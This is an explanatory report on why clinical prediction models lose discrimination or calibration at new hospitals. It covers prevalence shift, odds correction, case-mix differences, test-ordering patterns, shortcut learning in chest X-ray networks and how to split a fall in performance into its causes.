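A prevalence shift doesn't change AUROC, because AUROC depends on how scores are distributed among people with the disease and among people without it, not on the size of each group.

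In the five-patient example from the first section, the patient with diabetes had the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC was 0.83. If we triple the number of patients without diabetes and keep their scores the same, the patient with diabetes has the higher score in 15 of 18 pairs, and the AUROC is still 0.83. But the predicted risks now add up to 3.6, while only two patients have diabetes, so the expected-to-observed ratio rises from 1 to 1.8.

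Correcting the risks does not change the AUROC either, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same number keeps the patients in the same order. A developer who checks only the AUROC will therefore see 0.83 at the hospital and 0.83 in the area, with or without the correction. A calibration slope of 1 also stays at 1, because the error adds the same amount to everyone's log odds. To find the error, developers have to compare the average predicted risk with the actual frequency of the disease.

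The error can be very large even in a real model with a respectable AUROC. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested a publicly released model called EchoNext-Mini on 45,878 patients from the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC-IV records. The model estimates a patient's risk of structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, both overall and for 11 specific conditions. For aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, the AUROC was 0.78, but the average predicted risk was 40% when only 5.1% of the patients had the condition. For all 11 conditions, the predictions were so inflated that giving every patient the average risk would have been more accurate.

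On the test data released with the model, the average predicted risk of aortic stenosis was already 34%, compared with an actual frequency of 5.3%, so moving the model to Boston did not cause the overestimation. The model's outputs looked like those of a model trained on data in which half the patients had each condition. Otabor and colleagues therefore corrected the odds from a prevalence of 50% to the prevalence in the training data, which is listed in the public release. The average predicted risk of aortic stenosis in Boston fell to just under 5%, and the predictions for 10 of the 11 conditions became more useful than giving every patient the average risk.

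The exception was pericardial effusion, or fluid around the heart. It affected 0.6% of the Boston patients but 1.3% of those in the released dataset, and the corrected risks still averaged about 2%. The correction had used the training prevalence in place of the local one, which works only if the two are close. Recalibration fitted to outcomes in Boston worked better for this condition.

### When the signs of disease differ too

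The odds correction works only if P(X|Y) is the same in both places. That condition fails in the gallstones table from the previous section, where both diabetes and gallstones raised the chance of admission. In that population, 10% of people had gallstones whether or not they had diabetes. Among admitted patients, 17% of those with diabetes had gallstones (19 of 109), compared with 36% of those without diabetes (90 of 252). Admission changed the proportion with diabetes both among people with gallstones and among people without them, by different amounts.

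A model trained on the admitted patients would learn the risks in the first column below. The second column gives the same risks after correcting the odds from a prevalence of 30% to 10%.

| | Risk of diabetes among admitted patients | After the correction | True risk in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallstones | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| No gallstones | 36% | 12.5% | 10% |

The correction lowers both risks, but it multiplies the odds in both rows by the same factor, so it cannot remove the false difference between them. The predicted risk for people with gallstones is now half their true risk. Here the problem would show in the AUROC, because gallstones help to rank the admitted patients (AUROC 0.59) but not the population (0.50).

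The correction can also make an accurate model wrong. In the earlier example where selection depended only on age and obesity, prevalence in the records was also 30%, yet the model learned the correct risks of 42% and 2%. The correction would change these to 16% and 0.5%. To decide whether to apply it, analysts need to know why prevalence is 30% in one place and 10% in the other.

The direction of cause and effect helps to predict whether a model's discrimination or calibration will change. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) distinguishes models that predict an effect from its causes, as many prognostic models do, from models that infer a cause from its effects, as many diagnostic models do. Pneumonia, for example, causes a shadow on an X-ray. If more patients have pneumonia, the shadows should look much as they did before, so P(X|Y) is stable.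 Discrimination then stays the same and calibration changes. Smoking, however, helps to cause heart attacks. If an area has more smokers, it will have more heart attacks, but the risk for a given smoker should stay the same. Discrimination then changes but calibration holds, so a prevalence correction would make calibration worse.

The diabetes model falls partly into both categories, because high blood sugar and thirst are effects of diabetes, whereas age and obesity contribute to causing it. A model that uses all four predictors could need a partial correction, and the analysts would have to check its predicted risks against outcomes in local patients.

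### Thirty imaging tasks

Researchers can measure the effects of a pure prevalence shift most easily by creating the shift themselves. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) did this for 30 medical image classification tasks, using public datasets of 1,200 to 121,583 images that included X-rays, brain scans, retinal photographs and endoscopy images. They trained a neural network for each task and tested it first on data with equal numbers of images in each class, then on new test sets drawn so that the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest.

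Calibration generally got worse as the gap in prevalence grew. *Temperature scaling*, the most popular method of recalibrating neural networks, did not solve the problem. It divides the model's raw scores by a single number, which makes the predictions more or less extreme but cannot move them all up or down. Godau and colleagues added a constant for each class and fitted the adjustment on the original data, giving more weight to the classes that would be more common in the new setting. This kept the calibration error close to zero even when one class was ten times as common as another.

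The second problem was the decision rule, which turns a probability into a diagnosis. Thresholds tuned on the balanced data were no longer optimal once prevalence changed. Choosing the most probable class after recalibration gave the highest accuracy at every prevalence and reduced the error rate by an average of 25% compared with using the original probabilities.

Finally, some popular performance measures changed with prevalence even though the network stayed the same. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, differed by up to 0.46 between the development test and the new setting. In the running example, it would fall from 0.71 at the hospital to 0.44 in the area. Accuracy is also misleading. The diabetes model is right 80% of the time in both places, but in the area a doctor could be right 90% of the time by telling everyone they don't have diabetes. AUROC was stable, as the theory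 predicts, and so was *expected cost*, which weights the errors in each class by how common that class will be in the new setting.

Few researchers account for any of this. Godau and colleagues found 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same datasets, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. About three quarters did not report a decision rule.

Because the researchers created the new test sets by resampling images from the same source, P(X|Y) was the same by design. The experiment therefore measures the damage from a prevalence shift alone and confirms that the correction works when its assumption holds. It cannot show how often the assumption holds when a model is used at another hospital, and the researchers still call for validation on data from the new setting.

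### Antibiotic resistance at four hospitals

A study of antibiotic resistance tested the correction on real differences between hospitals. Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic one to three days before laboratory results show which drugs will work. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) used 7.5 million test results from four American academic medical centres to build models that predict resistance from patients' health records. Their web tool lets a hospital enter its own resistance rate and then applies the odds correction described above.

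They tested the correction by training models on three of the centres and applying them to the fourth, leaving out each centre in turn. They measured the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients with similar predictions. The correction reduced this error in 15 of 20 combinations of model and hospital, and the mean fell from 4.4 to 3.3 percentage points. In five combinations, the local resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least three points. The correction reduced the error in four of these, and the mean across the five fell from 6.1 to 3.7 points. AUROC stayed the same because the correction cannot change it.

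These gains are modest, partly because the centres were similar, with overall resistance ranging only from about 18% to 23%. When the researchers resampled the data to simulate bigger differences between centres, the correction cut the median error from 20 points to 6 at a local resistance rate of 40%. But this simulation, like the imaging experiment, kept P(X|Y) fixed. The results from the real hospitals are more informative, though less impressive. The correction usually helped, but it left more than half of the error in place even where prevalence had changed most.

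The test also favored the models because Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues corrected each one with the true resistance rate among the patients they tested it on. A hospital that adopts the tool would have to rely on past resistance rates, which may be out of date.

### A diabetes model in Chicago

When a model is used in a very different population, prevalence is seldom the only thing that changes. *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays* (2026) reports a test of a neural network that estimates from a chest X-ray whether a patient has type 2 diabetes. The network appears to rely largely on the distribution of body fat. Its developers trained it on a mostly suburban population, and researchers in Chicago applied it to patients at an urban academic medical centre.

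| | Original patients | Chicago patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 153,168 | 39,908 |
| Mean age | 56 | 46.5 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 75% | 14% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 6% | 53% |
| Latino | 7% | 23% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 19% | 26% |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.79 |

If prevalence had been the only difference, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.84. The drop to 0.79 is too large to be chance, so the X-rays of people with diabetes, of people without it, or both must have differed between the two places, or the hospitals recorded diabetes differently. The Chicago patients were also nearly ten years younger on average and lived in much poorer areas. An AUROC of 0.79 is still good in such a different population, and the researchers conclude that the model generalises well.

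That conclusion is about ranking. A rise in prevalence from 19% to 26% would, on its own, multiply everyone's odds of diabetes by about 1.5, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would really have a risk of 27%. Comparing the average predicted risk in Chicago with the 26% who had diabetes would show whether the model underestimated risk in this way, but the paper's main text does not give this comparison. It gives calibration slopes for subgroups, which were about 1 for White patients, 0.94 for Black patients, 1.08 for Latino patients and 1.26 for Asian patients. It does not specify whether these slopes belong to the original model or to one of the versions that the researchers refitted in Chicago. In either case, the slope can be near 1 even when all the predicted risks are too low.

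### Finding the local prevalence

To use the correction, analysts need an estimate of how common the disease is in the population where doctors will use the model. Godau and colleagues suggest taking this estimate from medical records or epidemiological studies, or estimating it from the new data.

Published prevalence figures are the easiest option, but they have to match the model's outcome and the patients it will be used on. A survey that includes undiagnosed diabetes will give a higher figure than one that counts only diagnosed cases. If doctors will use the model only on adults who come to a clinic, they need the prevalence among those adults, not among all adults in the area.

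Analysts can also test a random sample of the target population. If 20 of 200 adults have diabetes, the estimated prevalence is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%.

The third option is to work backwards from the model's own flags, without any new diagnoses. Since the flagged group consists of true and false positives,

prevalence = [share flagged − (1 − specificity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

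In the target population the model flags 260 of every 1,000 people, so the estimate is (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 10%. The journal version of the imaging study, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that such data-driven estimates were accurate and reliable across the 30 tasks. But they depend on the same assumption as the correction itself. If the model's specificity in the area were 75% instead of 80%, it would flag 305 people per 1,000, and the formula would give a prevalence of 17.5% instead of 10% because it would count the extra false alarms as extra disease.

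### What a wrong estimate costs

An error in the assumed prevalence multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor. The table gives the corrected risk for three patients, and the PPV at 80% sensitivity and specificity, under different assumptions about the target population.

| Assumed prevalence | Hospital risk of 20% | Hospital risk of 50% | Hospital risk of 80% | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
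| 5% | 3% | 11% | 33% | 17% |
| 10% (true) | 6% | 21% | 51% | 31% |
| 15% | 9% | 29% | 62% | 41% |
| 30% (no correction) | 20% | 50% | 80% | 63% |

A rough estimate of prevalence is usually much better than none. If the true prevalence is 10%, assuming 15% makes everyone's predicted odds 1.6 times too high, whereas leaving the model uncorrected makes them 3.9 times too high. Any estimate between about 3% and 30% gives a smaller error in the odds than no correction. Godau and colleagues found that recalibration still worked well when the prevalences they used were slightly wrong.

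The harm from assuming the wrong prevalence depends on the decision. If the clinic orders a blood test when the corrected risk is at least 20%, the right prevalence puts the cut-off at a hospital risk of 49%. Assuming a prevalence of 5% raises the cut-off to 67%, and the clinic misses people it meant to test. Assuming 15% lowers it to 38%, and the clinic orders some unnecessary tests. For a cheap blood test, testing too many people is probably better than missing some, but that would not be true of a risky operation.

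When the prevalence is uncertain, analysts can repeat the calculation over a plausible range. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* does this for a model that predicts whether a laboratory will find bacteria in a patient's blood. It holds sensitivity and specificity fixed and recalculates PPV and other measures for rates of positive cultures from 5% to 15%. The pipeline's developers warn that this does not replace external validation.

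Even a correction based on local outcomes can be dangerous if it feeds into an automatic decision. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a system that sorted lung cancer patients by their predicted risk of death within 24 months. It could clear a patient without human review, flag the patient as urgent or leave the decision to a doctor. They applied it to 123 patients, 28 of whom died within that time. With uncorrected risks, the system left every decision to a doctor. After a correction for the local death rate, it left only 42.5% of decisions to a doctor, but cleared 39% of the patients who later died.

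The system's safety check did not catch this. The designers had set the system to include the true outcome among its predictions for 90% of patients, and it still did so for 91% after the correction. Most patients survived, so the system could meet the overall target while failing many of those who died. At this death rate, a 90% target guarantees only that the predictions include death for at least 56% of the patients who died. The figures are averages over 200 random splits of a small dataset and varied widely between splits. For a second model, the correction made almost no difference.

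## When the patients or the local practice differ

A prevalence shift does not change AUROC, so when the X-ray model for diabetes fell from 0.84 to 0.79 in Chicago, something else must have differed too. The case mix may have differed, making Chicago patients with and without diabetes harder to tell apart, even if a given X-ray indicated the same risk of diabetes in both places. Or the same X-ray may have indicated a different risk in Chicago. This often happens with routine data because hospitals differ in how they test, scan and record patients.

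### Why AUROC depends on the mix of patients

In the earlier example, selection depended only on age and obesity, so the hospital and the area differ in case mix, P(X), but not in P(Y|X). The model learned the correct risks of 42% for older people with obesity and 2% for everyone else, yet its AUROC differs between the hospital and the area.

| | Hospital records | Surrounding area |
|---|---|---|
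| Older people with obesity | 700 of 1,000 | 2,000 of 10,000 |
| Their share of people with diabetes | 98% | 84% |
| Their share of people without diabetes | 58% | 13% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.86 |

(When a model gives only two different scores, its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two percentages.)

At the hospital, the model is worse at distinguishing patients with diabetes from those without it, because most of those without it are also older people with obesity. In a clinic that saw only older people with obesity, the model would give everyone a risk of 42%. Its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance, even though every predicted risk would still be correct.

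Most models give many different scores. If the scores of people with the disease and of people without it each follow a bell curve of the same width, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. To see why, pick one person from each group at random and subtract one score from the other. The difference has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent scores add up. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero. A d of 1.2 gives an AUROC of 0.80, and a d of 0.8 gives 0.71.

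Referral can easily cause a change of this size. General hospitals provide secondary care and refer difficult cases to tertiary hospitals. Suppose a model for ovarian tumours has a d of 1.2 in general hospitals, where many women have plainly harmless cysts. Doctors rarely refer those women to tertiary hospitals, so the benign tumours there look more like malignant ones. If d falls to 0.8, the AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.71, even though the risk for any given tumour is the same in both settings.

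Referral also makes malignant tumours more common, so an analyst might wrongly apply the odds correction for prevalence. Checking calibration in local patients helps avoid this mistake. If the AUROC has fallen but the predicted risks still match the observed frequencies, the patients are probably just more alike.

### When a change of case mix makes the risks wrong

When the case mix changes, a model's predicted risks stay accurate only if they were right for each kind of patient, and a model that is too simple gets some of them wrong. Suppose a model gives the same risk to everyone with obesity, when the true risk of diabetes is 20% for moderate obesity and 50% for severe obesity. At the hospital, half of the patients with obesity have the severe form, so the model learns a risk of 35%. In the surrounding area, only one in ten does, so the average risk is 23%, but the model still predicts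 35%. It overestimates the risk for most people with obesity and underestimates it for those with severe obesity, who need treatment most. A model that used body mass index could have learned both risks and would have needed no correction.

A model can also fail because its training data include too few patients of some kind. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) describes a model that predicts death in intensive care from vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data, trained in one geographical region and applied in another. Earlier work had found only limited drops in performance in this setting, so the researchers created a larger shift by removing some of the older patients from the training data. When they trained a new model on data augmented to reduce the age difference, performance in the new region improved by 10.8% and the drop between regions shrank by 36.6%. Most of the drop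 remained, and the researchers point to other differences between the regions, such as how vital signs vary with age and demographics.

Even hospitals of the same type can differ enough to affect a model's calibration. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied patients at six tertiary academic hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. They tested models from one hospital on patients from another and measured how much the two groups differed in their characteristics and outcomes. Calibration tended to be worse when the groups differed more. The rank correlation between group difference and calibration error was 0.61 among patients who had only surgery and 0.74 among those who also had chemotherapy, where 1 would mean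 that the two always rose together.

Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that a successful external validation may only show that the second hospital happened to resemble the first. Their measure of difference combines characteristics and outcomes, so it can't separate case mix from changes in the risk for a given patient. They expect both kinds of difference, because standards of care and factors missing from the data, such as tumour genetics, vary between centres.

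### Predictors that record what staff did

Local practice affects a model most directly when the predictors describe the work of doctors and nurses. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, define two ways this happens. Whether a measurement exists can carry information about the patient's health (*informative presence*), and so can the timing or frequency of measurements (*informative observation*). In their example of informative presence, one patient has a single blood pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest, while another has none because the pressure stayed normal and nobody saw a need to measure it.

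Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information such patterns carry. They used the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year, except those over 89 or with unknown age or sex. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they compared how well the test's result and its timing predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later. Timing included the hour and day of the order and the time since any earlier test of the same kind.

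Doctors use the white blood cell count to look for infection, among other things. In one study, the odds of dying were 1.45 times as high for patients who had this test as for those who did not, after adjustment for age, sex and race. The time of the test often mattered more than the result.

| White blood cell count | Alive after three years |
|---|---|
| Normal, tested at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally high, tested at 4 pm | 91.4% |
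| Abnormally low, tested at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Abnormally high, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |
| Abnormally low, at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |

Patients who had a blood test at 4 am had worse outcomes, though the test itself did not harm them. Doctors seldom order one at that hour unless they think the patient is sick, so the order reflects their judgement. Many of these patients were already in hospital, but adjusting for that explained only part of the association.

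The white blood cell count was not unusual. For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), simply having the test on record was associated with whether patients survived. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests, typically ordered at routine check-ups in the two hospitals. For 174 tests, either the result or information about the ordering of the test improved on predictions from age, sex and race. The ordering information predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of those 174 (68%).

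Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one kind of test at a time, so a model with a full set of diagnoses and results would probably gain less from the timing of tests. The records also date from 2001 to 2006. But their finding that test orders are highly informative is consistent with sicker patients having more data. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on these patterns might be useful only at the two hospitals that produced them.

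### Using the pattern of testing in a model

The pattern of testing does improve predictions where the model was built, so many developers include it on purpose. Sisk and colleagues found 36 articles with methods for doing so. In 24 of them, the method was to add a predictor that describes the measurements, such as how many times staff took a patient's blood, or whether they took it at all. In a logistic regression this looks like

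log odds of disease = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Z + γR

where X is the test result, Z stands for the other predictors, and R is 1 for patients who had the test and 0 for the rest. Patients without a result still need a value for X, which the software fills in with an estimate. The coefficient γ measures what the order itself adds.

Sisk and colleagues recommend that developers consider these methods, but warn that the link between testing and disease may not hold elsewhere. Suppose, as an invented example, that the regional hospital's doctors order a cholesterol test for 40% of patients, mainly those who seem likely to have diabetes or heart disease. Diabetes affects 60% of the tested patients and 10% of the others, which gives the hospital its overall rate of 30%. A model that predicts diabetes using only whether a patient had the test has an AUROC of 0.79.

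Clinics in the surrounding area give every adult a cholesterol test at check-ups, so the model predicts a 60% risk of diabetes for everyone and its AUROC is 0.5. Only 10% of these adults have diabetes. Correcting the odds for the lower prevalence reduces the predicted risk to 28%, which is still nearly three times too high. The correction wrongly assumes that people with diabetes are tested as often in the area as at the hospital, and that the same is true of people without it.

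The same problem can arise even if the model stays at the same hospital. Once a hospital starts to use a model that needs a cholesterol result, staff will order the test for more patients, and the fact that a patient was tested will be less informative about their health. A feedback loop can also form if a high predicted risk leads nurses to measure a patient more often and the model treats frequent measurement as a sign of danger. The predicted risk will then rise again even if the patient is no worse. Sisk and colleagues therefore advise developers to validate such models regularly and update them if necessary.

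### When the same order means different things

A clue can mislead even if staff at two hospitals order a test equally often. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* with a constructed example of two groups of clinicians, who can be thought of as the staff of hospitals A and B. Half of the patients at each hospital have the condition the model is meant to detect, and staff order an extra test when they are worried about a patient. Their judgement is right 90% of the time at hospital A and 60% of the time at hospital B, both for patients who have the condition and for those who don't.

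The model's only useful predictor is whether staff ordered the test. When trained on equal numbers of patients from both hospitals, it learns the average risk, which is 75% with an order and 25% without.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk for patients with an order | 75% | 75% |
| True risk for patients with an order | 90% | 60% |
| Patients classified correctly | 90% | 60% |
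| Brier score | 0.1125 | 0.2625 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which counts as 1 for patients with the condition and 0 for the others, so lower is better. Predicting a 50% risk for every patient would score 0.25. The model does worse than that at hospital B because it relies too heavily on the staff's judgement.

The hospital's usual checks would miss this. Half of the patients at each hospital have the condition, so there is no difference in prevalence to correct. Staff at each hospital also order the test for half of their patients, so monitoring the frequency of orders would show no change. But an order is stronger evidence of the condition at hospital A than at hospital B. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of the condition by 9 at hospital A (90% divided by 10%) and by 1.5 at hospital B (60% divided by 40%).

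Yang and colleagues also give a general formula for the damage. When a hospital uses a model that learned the correct risks somewhere else,

extra Brier score = average of (risk learned elsewhere − true local risk)²

The baseline is the best possible model for local patients that uses the same predictors, which would score 0.24 at hospital B. Predicting 75% when the true risk is 60% adds 0.15², or 0.0225. A model trained only at hospital A would predict 90%, which adds 0.09, for a score of 0.33.

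The example is meant to isolate one mechanism and does not imply that moving a model always makes it perform worse. A model moved to a hospital with more reliable staff will classify more patients correctly, as the results for hospital A show, but its predicted risks will not be extreme enough.

Real models may rely on such clues a great deal. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, performed almost as well as published models based on full health records. Such predictions can still be correct, but they may mostly reflect what the staff already think, and the clue will be missing if doctors want a warning before they suspect the condition themselves. Antibiotic orders raise this problem for models that predict sepsis.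 Checking that every predictor was available at the prediction time will not reveal it, because the order was already in the record by then.

### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

*Shortcut learning* means relying on a clue that goes with the outcome in the training data but is not a sign of the disease itself. The best-known medical case involves images, although they might seem less dependent on local habits than test orders.

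Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives each model's AUROC on X-rays not used to train it.

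| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The first two networks did worse at each other's hospital than at their own. They also did worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the X-rays there were of patients with pneumonia, so the differences could have been due to chance.

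The third network had an AUROC of 0.931 on a test set that combined new images from NIH and Mount Sinai, far higher than at either hospital alone. This was because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. In most pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, the first came from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone would have given an AUROC of 0.861.

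The networks could easily have used this rule. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of NIH images, most regions of the picture were enough on their own to identify the source.

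The researchers built five training sets to test whether the difference in prevalence caused the shortcut. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
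| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about equally well at its training hospitals and in Indiana. With unequal rates, it did better at its training hospitals and worse in Indiana. The small number of Indiana cases makes the exact size of the loss there uncertain, but the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana was statistically significant in all four unequal sets. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison, where the hospitals also differed in their patients' age and severity of illness and in how they labelled the images. Training on many sites can still help. The network trained on both sources had the highest AUROC in Indiana, at 0.815, but its AUROC of 0.931 at the training hospitals overestimated how well it would do there.

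Building a model for a single hospital does not remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a neural network could distinguish inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with their colours inverted. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the inpatient images and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so the type of scanner could help predict pneumonia. The researchers noticed the inverted colours only when they looked through the images by hand.

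Other studies from the period found similar clues. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018), the source of the hip fracture network that dropped to near chance on matched patients, examined clues such as the department, the scanner model and the date of the scan. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek and Erion (2020) examined whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Staff often use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand, so the view is a clue to severity. A pneumonia network trained so that its output did not depend on the view did better at hospitals outside its training data, which suggests that relying on the view had made predictions worse.

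The 2026 test in Chicago shows that newer imaging models can still lose discrimination when used in a new setting, but either a different case mix or the models' reliance on a shortcut could explain the drop.

### Splitting a fall in performance into its causes

Analysts can estimate how much of a fall in performance comes from each cause if they have outcomes from the new hospital. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of straightforward patients and 30% of complex ones at a general hospital where 80% of patients are straightforward. Its overall error rate is 14%. At a tertiary centre where only 30% of patients are straightforward, the model still misclassifies 10% of straightforward patients but misclassifies 40% of complex ones, so its overall error rate is 31%.

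To split the increase of 17 points, apply the general hospital's error rates to the tertiary centre's patients. The result is 24% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30%). The first 10 points, from 14% to 24%, come from case mix. The other 7, from 24% to 31%, arise because the model makes more errors on patients of the same kind. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the general formula, which in this report's notation is

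E_T[error] − E_H[error] = {E_T[r_H(X)] − E_H[r_H(X)]} + E_T[r_T(X) − r_H(X)]

Here E_H and E_T are averages over patients at the original hospital and in the target population, and r_H(X) and r_T(X) are the model's error rates in each for patients with predictors X. The part in curly brackets is due to case mix, and the last part is due to a changed relationship between predictors and outcome.

The formula has a practical problem. If the original hospital never treated patients of some kind, nobody knows what the model's error rate for them would have been there. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the two places only on the kinds of people that both have. To find them, they train a second model to guess from the predictors which place a person comes from. People whom it can't place with confidence are common to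 both, and they get the most weight. The fall in performance then has three parts:

1. The target has more people of the kinds that both places share, and the model already found these people difficult.
2. Among the shared kinds of people, the same predictors go with different outcomes.
3. The target has people of kinds that were rare or absent in training, and the model does badly on them.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on employment data and satellite images, but it works the same way on medical records. In one employment experiment, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicted whether a person had a job with 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. In two others, the model was meant for the general population, but the training data contained only people aged 25 or under in one experiment and too many of them in the other. The table shows how many percentage points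 of error each part added.

| Experiment | Difficult people more common | Changed relationship | People rare in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Trained only on people up to 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Trained on too many people up to 25 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

About three quarters of the fall in accuracy in Maryland came from a changed relationship between the predictors and employment. This part was 6.3 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so it was clearly the largest. Cai and colleagues knew the reason because they had deliberately left education out of the predictors. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than West Virginians, and education affects employment. When the researchers added education and trained a new model, still only on West Virginians, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

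The two age experiments needed other remedies. In one, the model was trained only on young people, and new data from all ages raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the other, the training data included older people but too many young ones, and giving more weight to the older people raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

The Maryland result also shows that the split depends on which predictors the analysts have. The two states' populations differed in education, which is a difference in case mix, but it appeared as a changed relationship only because the model did not include education. Similarly, if two hospitals' patients differ in family history and neither hospital records it, this difference in case mix will look like a change in the risk for a given patient. A large second part is therefore a reason to look for both missing predictors and differences in local practice.

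The method also needs some patients with known outcomes in the target population, although fewer than training a new model would take. It fails if the two places have no kinds of patients in common. It works only for measures that average an error over individual patients, such as accuracy or the Brier score. AUROC compares pairs of patients, so analysts could not split the fall in Chicago this way without switching to another measure.

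Splitting the fall in accuracy further, by predictor, can help a hospital decide what to fix. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that wants to predict which heart failure patients will return to hospital, using a model trained on patients in general. If accuracy falls because certain diagnoses are more common among heart failure patients, retraining the model may help. But if it falls because staff record those diagnoses differently for these patients, changing how they record them may be better.

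## When the recorded outcome is not the disease

Differences in how staff record diagnoses can also affect what a model learns to predict. The regional hospital's model learns from recorded diagnoses, so a person with diabetes counts as healthy if no doctor ordered the test or nobody entered the right code.

Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups have diabetes, but doctors have diagnosed 90% of the cases in group A and only 60% in group B.

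| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 20% | 20% |
| Share of cases with a diagnosis | 90% | 60% |
| Prevalence in the records | 18% | 12% |

A model that perfectly matches the records predicts an average risk of 18% in group A and 12% in group B, so it understates group B's risk by 40%. If the clinic orders a blood test when the predicted risk reaches 15%, a person in group A with a true risk of 17% will get the test, but a person in group B with a true risk of 24% will not.

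For patients with the same predictors, and as long as nobody without the disease receives a diagnosis,

recorded risk = true risk × share of cases with a diagnosis

A test on held-out records cannot reveal the error, because those records also show 18% and 12%, so the expected-to-observed ratio is 1 in both groups. External validation will not reveal it either if doctors at the second hospital miss the same cases.

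### How many cases the records miss

Around 30% of people with type 2 diabetes in England are undiagnosed, according to an estimate cited in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026). This gap is hard to measure with ordinary records because doctors choose whom to test. UK Biobank, however, took blood from participants at enrolment whether or not a doctor wanted a test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. For diabetes, it used HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months.

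| | Diabetes | Chronic kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with values in the disease range who had no diagnosis or treatment on record | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of these who had one within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |

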